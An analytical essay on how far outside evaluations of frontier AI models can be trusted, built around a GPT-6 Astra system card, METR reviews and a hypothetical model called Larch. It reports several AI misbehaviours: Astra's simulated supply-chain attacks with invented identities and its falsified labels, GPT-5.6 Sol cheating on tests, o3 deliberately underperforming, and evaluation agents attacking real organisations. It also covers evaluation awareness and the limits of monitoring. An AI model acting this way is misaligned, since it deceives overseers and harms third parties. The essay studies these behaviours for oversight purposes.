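On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one step above "High" in the company's framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from five named outside evaluators and four unnamed ones. Some of its accounts of these evaluations give a reader a fair idea of what the evaluators could have found, but others report little more than that external experts tested the model.

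### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI names three evaluators besides UK AISI and SecureBio. Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage, Irregular measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and Gray Swan makes tools that attack AI systems automatically. The four unnamed firms tried to jailbreak Astra, that is, to find prompts that would get it to do things its developer trained it to refuse.

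| Evaluator | What it tested | Version | Time | A main result in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Attacks outside the permitted scope, sabotage of safety research, abilities that could help evade monitoring | Not stated | "Limited" for the monitoring tests | Attacks in 60 of 499 simulations when the rules did not mention internet access |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final | Three days | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |
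| SecureBio | Biological abilities and safeguards | Pre-release, one version that does not refuse, and two with safeguards | Not stated | Refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated | Solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads) | With safeguards on | Not stated | 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds |
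| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | With safeguards on | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

OpenAI gives the length of the testing period in days only for Apollo. The card does not disclose whether OpenAI paid these evaluators or could have stopped them from publishing, and it does not link any outside finding to the decision to release Astra. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used an internal report on safeguards when making its recommendation. The card summarizes that report, but readers can't tell how much weight the group gave to outside evidence.

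OpenAI rated Astra in the three areas its framework covers: High for biological and chemical weapons, Critical for cyberattacks, and below High for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Outsiders tested Astra in the first two areas, but the card describes no outside test of self-improvement. OpenAI based its self-improvement rating on five evaluations it ran itself, including one in which Astra scored 78% at debugging real research experiments.

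An outside check seems most valuable for a determination like this one. If OpenAI wrongly puts a model below a threshold, it may leave out safeguards the model needs, whereas the opposite mistake adds unnecessary ones.

In cybersecurity, the outside results were less alarming than OpenAI's conclusion. A model can reach the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

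OpenAI's own experts got a different result. They supervised Astra without giving it ideas, and it broke into a version of a widely used browser after 29 hours. That version lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The Critical determination therefore probably depended mainly on internal evidence. This case shows that outside testers do not always find more than the developer.

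### The two most informative passages

OpenAI's account of Apollo's work is short but covers most of what a reader would want to know. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In one of the six simulated environments it used, Astra had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt described the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

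Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers and users intend), because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and there was so little time for the evaluation. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning showed this recognition in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI published Apollo's conclusion even though it removes most of the value of figures that make Astra look far more honest than its predecessor.

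The passage also discloses that Apollo lacked access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Apollo instead compared Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model, GPT-5.5, which recognised a test in 27.7% of samples at the first of the two settings. It therefore could not say whether Astra is more aware of tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced.

The other passage concerns supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people build on. UK AISI designed a new test after models had carried out such attacks on real open-source projects. In the test, Astra was given a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Everything was simulated, and other language models generated the responses from websites and tools.

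In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects that had nothing to do with the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

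Because OpenAI gives both rates, readers can see that changing the instructions reduced the attacks about thirtyfold. Either rate alone would have given a very different impression of the model. The card also includes UK AISI's main doubt about its own test. Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But UK AISI also notes that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

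In this passage, OpenAI does not give the version, the safeguards or the length of the test, and it describes no response to the finding. In the card's overview, the company claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but it does not mention UK AISI's result.

### The two least informative passages

The four unnamed firms get much less space, although their work concerns the safeguards that are supposed to stop criminals from using a Critical model. OpenAI describes its relationships with them as longstanding and says they combined human expertise with automated methods. They found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to get the model to do things that the company's policies are meant to block, without making the model much worse at the task.

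The card omits how long the firms spent, how many people took part, and how many jailbreaks nearly met the criteria. For example, a prompt that reliably unlocked one dangerous kind of help but made the model less capable might not have counted. OpenAI does not explain why it withholds the firms' names, though it names Irregular and Gray Swan elsewhere in the same card.

The firms' access also makes "none" hard to interpret. They used a special testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI calls this "grey-box" access. On the scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed, grey-box access would include output probabilities and permission to train the model further, and OpenAI mentions neither. The access it describes is closer to black-box access with extra information about the safeguards.

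OpenAI's internal testers could also read Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI then added mitigations. These jailbreaks may not have met the criteria applied to the outside firms, so the two results do not contradict each other. But they suggest that the firms might have found more with the same access.

The other weak passage is in an appendix that OpenAI added on 29 September. It covers dots, a product in which agents powered by Astra work continuously for a user. OpenAI says "internal and external teams" tried to trick dots into leaking data or obeying instructions planted by strangers. It does not name the external teams, say how many people they had, or separate their findings from those of its own staff.

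However, this passage comes closest to showing that testers changed a product. In response to the findings, OpenAI revised the rules on when dots must ask the user for confirmation, then retested some of the scenarios. It also admits that known vulnerabilities remained, but says it released dots anyway because the attacks typically took a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. It is unclear from the passage whether outside testers contributed to the changes.

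On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the card on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High in cybersecurity and biology but below Critical in cybersecurity. The appendix describes no outside tests of either model, and it does not say that there were none. This omission is a problem if either is a frontier model under California's law and the appendix is its transparency report, because a large developer must report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement even if there was none. OpenAI may have made that statement in another document.

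### Checking the developer's results against the outsiders'

When a developer and an outsider run similar tests, readers can compare the results. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions from SecureBio about problems in virology laboratories. Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct answers, which implies that it refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio excludes refusals from its scores. Calculated that way, OpenAI's result is 60.2% (55.78 ÷ 0.9267).

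SecureBio reported 57.8% on what appears to be the same test. The test has only 322 questions, so a gap of 2.4 percentage points could easily be chance, and the outside result therefore supports OpenAI's. Both scores are far above OpenAI's 31% threshold, which is based on expert virologists' scores.

OpenAI's and SecureBio's results differ more on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones (requests with both peaceful and harmful applications). Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six got a substantive answer, even though SecureBio tested a version with safeguards and OpenAI measured the model's responses alone. The two sets of requests differ, and SecureBio notes that some answers are much more dangerous than others.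 But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would probably think the safeguards were stronger than they are.

OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in its automated tests, while Gray Swan reports an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If 15 independent attempts each had the 0.21% success rate implied by OpenAI's tests, the chance of at least one success would be about 3% (1 − 0.9979^15). The different way of counting therefore explains some of the gap, and Gray Swan's selection of attacks may explain the rest.

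Many other outsiders contributed to the Astra card without evaluating the model. Dyno Therapeutics developed one of the biology tests, Velocity Bio supplied unpublished data for another, and a survey of 14 external experts informed the thresholds for three tests. OpenAI ran these tests and drew the conclusions, so they are first-party evaluations in the California Report's terms.

The words "third-party" and "external" can blur this distinction. Anthropic claims record scores on several "third-party benchmarks" in its card for Claude Opus 5, and reports in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an "external benchmark". These phrases mean that somebody else wrote the test. A developer can download such a benchmark and run it without any outsider seeing the model, so a high score is not evidence of third-party evaluation.

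### UK AISI's own account of Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, UK AISI published a post about its supply-chain test. The post's one-sentence summary is that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Astra card does not include that comparison, although OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in most other places, usually to Astra's advantage.

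*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a September 2026 article in The Next Web, reports that with OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The highest rate in the card is 12%. The rates may differ because the instructions were different or because the article and the card count different acts as an attack.

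UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out and may not have had comparable results for the older models, which could explain the missing comparison. But OpenAI updated the card on 29 September, the day after the post, and mentioned only dots in the change log for that date. OpenAI does disclose in the card that its monitor flagged Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials in simulated coding work, but it leaves out that Astra also carries out simulated supply-chain attacks more often.

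The post also shows that UK AISI could publish an unfavourable finding about Astra under its own name, but not whether OpenAI could review the text first. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. The Astra card could easily have included a similar sentence about each evaluator.

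Comparing cards from the same company can also show when a kind of outside test disappears. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, released earlier in 2026, had a separate section on UK AISI's testing of the cyber safeguards, and UK AISI published its own evaluation of that model's cyber capabilities. The Astra card includes UK AISI's results on alignment and on abilities relevant to monitoring, but none on cyber safeguards or overall hacking ability, even though Astra is the more dangerous model.

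UK AISI may not have finished testing Astra when OpenAI released it. According to the card, the institute found that summaries of the model's reasoning were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. It warned that this could undermine the monitoring it intended to use "during cyber evaluations", which suggests that it had not yet run those evaluations. If so, OpenAI released its first Critical model before a government institute had tested the ability that made it Critical, and the card does not explain why.

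### Incidents during testing and Anthropic's halt

One possible reason is that outside cyber testing had become risky. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI worked with the code-sharing platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users they had contacted. It also planned an independent review by METR, another evaluator.

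OpenAI published its own account of the incident. Two of the 19 events that UK AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from "another lab". The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and UK AISI had turned off the cyber filters on OpenAI's model. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits.

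OpenAI clearly describes its own part in the events but does not name the other company. UK AISI provided some of the missing information on 23 October in a post on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Each account includes details the other lacks, and neither would have appeared in a transparency report, because the incident happened during testing.

The Astra card shows evaluators taking more care. Irregular reported that it worked in closed environments without public internet access, and UK AISI simulated every tool and website. These precautions protect the public, but an agent with no real internet access may find it easier to work out that it is in a test. Astra sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in UK AISI's simulation.

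Anthropic halted all external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 and later resumed them. It described the halt in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 30 July, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

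Two Anthropic releases came out on either side of this period. Claude Opus 5 appeared on 24 July, the day after the halt began, so evaluators must have done nearly all their pre-release cyber testing before the halt. The introduction to the model's card includes a section called "External testing", which starts on page 11. The next chapter starts on page 12, so the section can't be much longer than a page, although a card may also give results from outside evaluators in its chapters on particular risks.

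Outside cyber tests were also less urgent for Opus 5 than for Anthropic's strongest models. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker at cyber offence than its general ability would suggest, partly because its training avoided the relevant skills.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day after its post about the halt. The halt probably covered some of the weeks in which outsiders would normally have tested them. In the models' card, Anthropic says they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. The card's opening summary of cyber results relies on Anthropic's "internal evaluation suite", on which the two models match or exceed Mythos 5.

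Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic refers to its "increased uncertainty" after the recent incidents in cyber evaluations and points readers to its August 2026 Risk Report, which it published in redacted form. This admission is useful, but it concerns how models behave during tests, not the gap in the tests themselves. To judge that gap, readers need to know which outside evaluators tested the two models' hacking ability and whether they did so before or after the halt.

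California's law does not require a developer to explain a halt like this one, and Anthropic commits in its framework to external evaluation only "as appropriate". Pausing tests for a few weeks seems reasonable if they might harm real organisations. If Anthropic released a new flagship model without outside tests, the Code of Practice would require it to tell the AI Office which exception applied. Neither exception (a similarly safe model or a failed search for evaluators) clearly covers a developer that suspended the tests itself.

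## What self-reported results can and cannot show

Readers of a transparency report can rarely repeat the developer's tests, so they have to decide how far to trust its conclusions. Suppose Larch's developer reports that the model is "below our threshold" for cyberattacks. The argument for giving that statement only limited confidence has four premises:

1. The developer chose the tests and the elicitation.
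2. Readers cannot see runs that the developer left out.
3. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
4. The developer gains from a favourable finding.

A reassuring result is good evidence only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Each of these premises describes a way a developer could publish the same statement about a dangerous model, often without being dishonest. The premises therefore weaken the statement as evidence, but they do not show that it is false.

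### What 40 failures can support

Even a perfectly fair and fully reported test has a statistical limit. Larch failed all 40 of its attempts to break into the mock network. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − p)^40. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

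The 95% upper bound on Larch's success rate is therefore about 7%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would end with 40 failures. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 7%. To claim that, the developer would also need an estimate of how likely each success rate was before the test.

The bound falls slowly as the number of attempts grows. The developer would need 299 failures in a row to bring it below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Rates this low can still matter because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a criminal who uses it against 1,000 similar networks has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63).

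The 7% bound also applies only to this task and this elicitation, in which every attempt used the same tools and a limit of 2 million tokens. If Larch failed because it lacked one ordinary hacking tool, another 1,000 failed attempts without that tool would lower the bound to 0.3% but would not show what Larch could do with it.

The nine attempts that ended at the token limit are hard to interpret for the same reason. Leaving them out gives 31 failures and a bound of about 9%, but that assumes the nine were no more likely to succeed than the others. They may have been the attempts in which Larch was making the most progress.

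### The developer chooses the tests and the elicitation

A developer makes many choices before a test produces a score, and a single one can move the result across a threshold. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs.

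GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

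| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure keeps the model from getting credit for work it did not do, but it may have been able to do some of that work honestly. Counting it as success makes little sense for a test of programming, though it would make more sense for a test of hacking, where finding an unintended way in is much of the skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so that method is not neutral. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

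METR published all three estimates and did not consider any of them robust. Suppose a developer's framework set a threshold at 50 hours, and the developer published only the first row of the table. The model's estimate and its whole 95% interval would be below the threshold. Readers would have no reason to suspect that another scoring rule put the model well above it.

The interval covers only the uncertainty that remains once the scoring rule is fixed. METR also suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so changing either could change the result again. In METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

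Somebody has to make these choices, however, and the developer is often the best qualified. Its engineers know which prompts and tools suit the model, and they can train it further or give it more computing power than an outsider could afford. OpenAI sent METR a setup guide for the software that lets GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, presumably because outsiders would not have found the best configuration on their own. OpenAI's own experts also got further with Astra than the outside firm Irregular did.

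This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks developers are bad at testing. But developers who can find a model's limits may not choose to look for them, and readers can't tell from a result reported as "below our threshold" how hard the developer tried. This concern would be much weaker if developers fixed the task, the scoring rule and the computing limits in their published frameworks before testing. California's law lets them decide how much of this to specify.

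### Readers cannot see the runs left out

The 7% bound assumes that the developer made 40 attempts and reported them all. Suppose Larch's true success rate is 8%, which is above the bound. A batch of 40 attempts then has only a 3.6% chance of no successes (0.92^40 ≈ 0.036). If the developer runs ten batches with slightly different settings, the chance that at least one has no successes rises to about 30%. A developer that published only that batch could truthfully write that Larch failed 40 times in a row, and readers would calculate a bound that was too low.

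This can happen without any intent to mislead. A team might discard an early batch because the mock network had a bug, and it is more likely to look for bugs after a surprising success than after the failures it expected. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

Results can also be missing because they concern unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up the company's own progress. Anthropic had estimated in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 times and attributed the difference to its use of data from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

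The gap is small. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval for METR's figure as 1.5 to 2.8, a range that includes Anthropic's estimate. But readers could not have found the gap from the card.

Selective reporting doesn't always make a model look safer. Companies like to advertise high scores, and in their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues worry about developers picking out their best runs. A careful safety team would also publish the model's highest hacking score, because it is trying to find the most the model can do. In that case, the unreported runs are mostly weaker ones, and omitting them does little harm.

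That reply works if the developer states that it has reported the best result from all its attempts. It works less well for a bare determination, where a high score would bring extra safeguards and delay instead of good publicity. The developer could remove most of the doubt with one sentence stating the total number of runs and why any were excluded. If a developer hid successful runs, some of its staff would know, and it would also risk breaking the ban on misleading statements.

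### A model may behave differently when it recognises a test

Apollo Research treated Astra's good behaviour as weak evidence because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and have traced part of its increase to training.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied one experimental training run from the development of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The researchers gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it will lie or break rules, and looked for signs in its written reasoning that it thought it was in such a test. These signs appeared in 2% of samples early in the run and 20.6% by the end, although the run included no training on alignment tests.

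Awareness of being tested matters because it can change how a model behaves. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning. The model took more actions that it hid from its users when they removed passages about being in a test, and fewer when they inserted such passages. The changes were clear but partial, and Hobbhahn, who is at Apollo, does not claim to know why. One possibility is that deleting the passages leaves some of the model's awareness in place.

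A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI figures on two Anthropic models. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that counted only unprompted mentions would conclude that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths, even though the ability to identify tests had more than tripled.

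*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model judged 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored highest.

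Even a measurement of whether models can spot a test depends on how they are asked. Li and colleagues found that a model's score could fall by up to 0.08 when every model was asked the same questions instead of the ones that worked best for it. They also measured only whether models can spot a test when asked, and a model that can do so may never consider whether it is being tested when doing ordinary work.

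However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments, though it treats the observed rate as a lower bound. The o3 study also includes contrary evidence that is more useful to readers of transparency reports. In tests of ability rather than alignment, signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test stayed at zero throughout training.

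A determination about hacking or biological weapons rests mainly on tests of ability. To spoil such a test, Larch would have to recognise it, have some reason to fail, and fail convincingly, which is a lot to assume about 40 attempts on a mock network. Evaluation awareness is a much bigger problem for a claim that Larch will not act against its developer's wishes, because a model that recognises the test can pass just by behaving well.

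The distinction is not completely reliable, though. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning by a model about how someone might be scoring or monitoring it. Metagaming increased in tests of ability as well. In one artificial test, the researchers told the finished version of o3 that a score above a certain level would block its release, and it underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of samples. Ordinary tests don't announce such a consequence, but the result shows that at least one released model would sometimes lower its own score when it had a reason to.

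Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it believes a simulation has no real consequences. UK AISI had this doubt about Astra's simulated attacks. Readers therefore cannot correct for awareness by assuming every model is a little more dangerous than its scores suggest.

More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. Hobbhahn described a scenario that mentioned a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini models. The model responded as if nothing called o4 or o5 existed, so the testers had to rewrite the scenario to accommodate this mistake. He also fears that trying to train awareness away might only make it less visible.

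The o3 study gives some support to that fear. In one test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples near the end of the training run to 2.7% for the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing down the reasoning that gave it away.

### The developer gains from a favourable finding

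A model below a threshold usually needs fewer safeguards and can reach customers sooner. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check "their own homework", because self-assessment has a poor record in other industries.

The incentive probably matters most in close cases. Staff at Larch's developer who want to release on schedule may find the argument for a 2 million token limit slightly more convincing than the argument for 10 million. If they resolve several such questions in the same direction, the score could be well below what a neutral team would have found, even if nobody falsified it.

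But developers do publish findings that are bad for them. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity even though the third-party results in its system card were less alarming than its own. It also printed Apollo's warning about the alignment tests, which cast doubt on some of the model's best results. Nobody forced either conclusion on the company, and both are evidence against the idea that developers report only what suits them.

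These examples give readers more reason to trust unfavourable findings than favourable ones. A company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to add safeguards, although a high cyber rating may impress customers who want a capable model. Readers see only the unfavourable findings that companies chose to publish, so these examples cannot show how many went unpublished.

A hypothetical example shows how much a favourable finding should reassure a reader. Suppose that 20 of 100 new models are above a threshold. Developers correctly report "below" for the other 80, so every report of "above" is correct, but they also report "below" for 30% of the models above the threshold, for any of the reasons above. That produces 86 reports of "below", six of them wrong. A reader who starts with a 20% estimate that a model is above the threshold should lower it to about 7% after reading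 "below" (6 ÷ 86). If developers missed 60% of the models above the threshold, the estimate should fall only to 13% (12 ÷ 92).

A developer's conclusion that its model is not dangerous is some evidence even when reported without supporting detail. How strong that evidence is depends on how often developers miss a dangerous model, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. Bommasani and colleagues note that there is still no rigorous science of AI evaluation. Readers can judge an individual report better if it gives enough detail to rule out some of the ways the developer could have missed a danger.

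### METR's assessment of four companies

Outside evaluators could supply some of that missing assurance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is one of the most ambitious attempts so far. It covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March, so it deals with the period that transparency reports leave out.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also answered questions about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the two agreed on which non-public details could appear in the public version.

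METR organised the evidence by whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause a particular kind of harm, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists what went into each part. To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgment.

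When assessing motive, METR gave little weight to tests of models' inclinations or to staged demonstrations. It relied more on information about how the companies trained their models and on recorded incidents. The incidents came from public documents such as system cards, private reports from the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

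METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not have sustained it against a determined effort by the company to find and shut it down. It expected this second finding to become less reassuring within months as models improved.

Incidents from a company's real work partly avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, because an agent that breaks a rule there is not performing for a test, even if it suspects that someone is monitoring it. However, METR could count only incidents that somebody had noticed and, in many cases, that the company had chosen to share.

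### An outside review that changed the picture

A second METR project led to a direct disagreement about a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentator's article (Brinsa, 2026), compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up significant but put it below a factor of 2.

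The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

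In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that by November METR's Ajeya Cotra believed the models appeared to have crossed Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

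Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers of the public report saw a fairly clear "no", while the private figures supported something closer to "probably not, but only just". An outsider could point out this difference because it had read both versions. The review also separates the question of whether a model has reached an early warning threshold from the question of whether the risk of catastrophe is high. A determination tends to merge the two, but a model can reach the threshold while the risk remains low.

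Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR in, showing it the less flattering version and letting it publish its disagreement. But Anthropic also used its right to heavily redact METR's assessment of the research speed-up. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. This is a reasonable defence, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment about evidence that almost nobody else can see.

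### Which limits remain for outsiders

When an outsider chooses the tests, the developer's interests no longer shape that choice, but the results still depend on the outsider's decisions. METR had no product to sell when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, yet its three scoring rules produced very different results. To judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator whose own measurement fails may therefore have to rely on the developer's.

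The same arithmetic applies to outside tests. Fernhill's 60 failures with Larch give an upper bound of nearly 5%. Only if the two tests were equally hard and used equally good elicitation can these failures be added to the developer's 40 to give a bound of 3%.

A third-party evaluator can see all of its own runs, which is a real improvement over relying on a developer's summary. However, it usually cannot see the developer's runs, and its readers cannot see either set in full. When a review is heavily redacted, readers have to trust the evaluator about the missing evidence, much as they would otherwise have trusted the developer.

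Evaluation awareness is as serious a problem for outside evaluators as for developers, and perhaps more serious if the evaluators have only a few days to build a convincing scenario. METR faced an unusual version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's misconduct was fairly easy to see, which reassured METR because a company that catches minor misconduct would probably catch something worse. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR would not know whether it had improved or had learned to hide its misconduct better. METR does not think testing through an ordinary external connection can settle this, because the answer depends on the developer's internal systems.

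Outside evaluators also need developers to keep working with them, and METR was unusually open in its Frontier Risk Report about how this affected its work. It let any company withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings, but a lack of criticism of one company does not show that the company did well.

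When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, which it understood to be only a check for confidential material. It still advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Evaluators who work inside the developer avoid some of these limits. Charnock and colleagues argue in their paper on embedded assessments that outsiders who test a model only through an external connection cannot properly judge the internal safeguards around it. But access alone may not be enough. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they had so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

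Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance from an outside review. At the lower levels, reviewers still rely heavily on what the company gives them, and the best current practice reaches only the first level. Reviewers could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the methods needed for the top two levels do not exist yet.

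## How a report can be checked and enforced

Readers of a transparency report can't rule out that the developer misled them, and outside evaluators usually can't either. Readers therefore depend partly on legal enforcement against developers that mislead the public. California can seek fines and protects some employees who report violations. From 2028, Illinois will also require every large frontier developer to have an annual independent audit.

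### The ban on misleading statements

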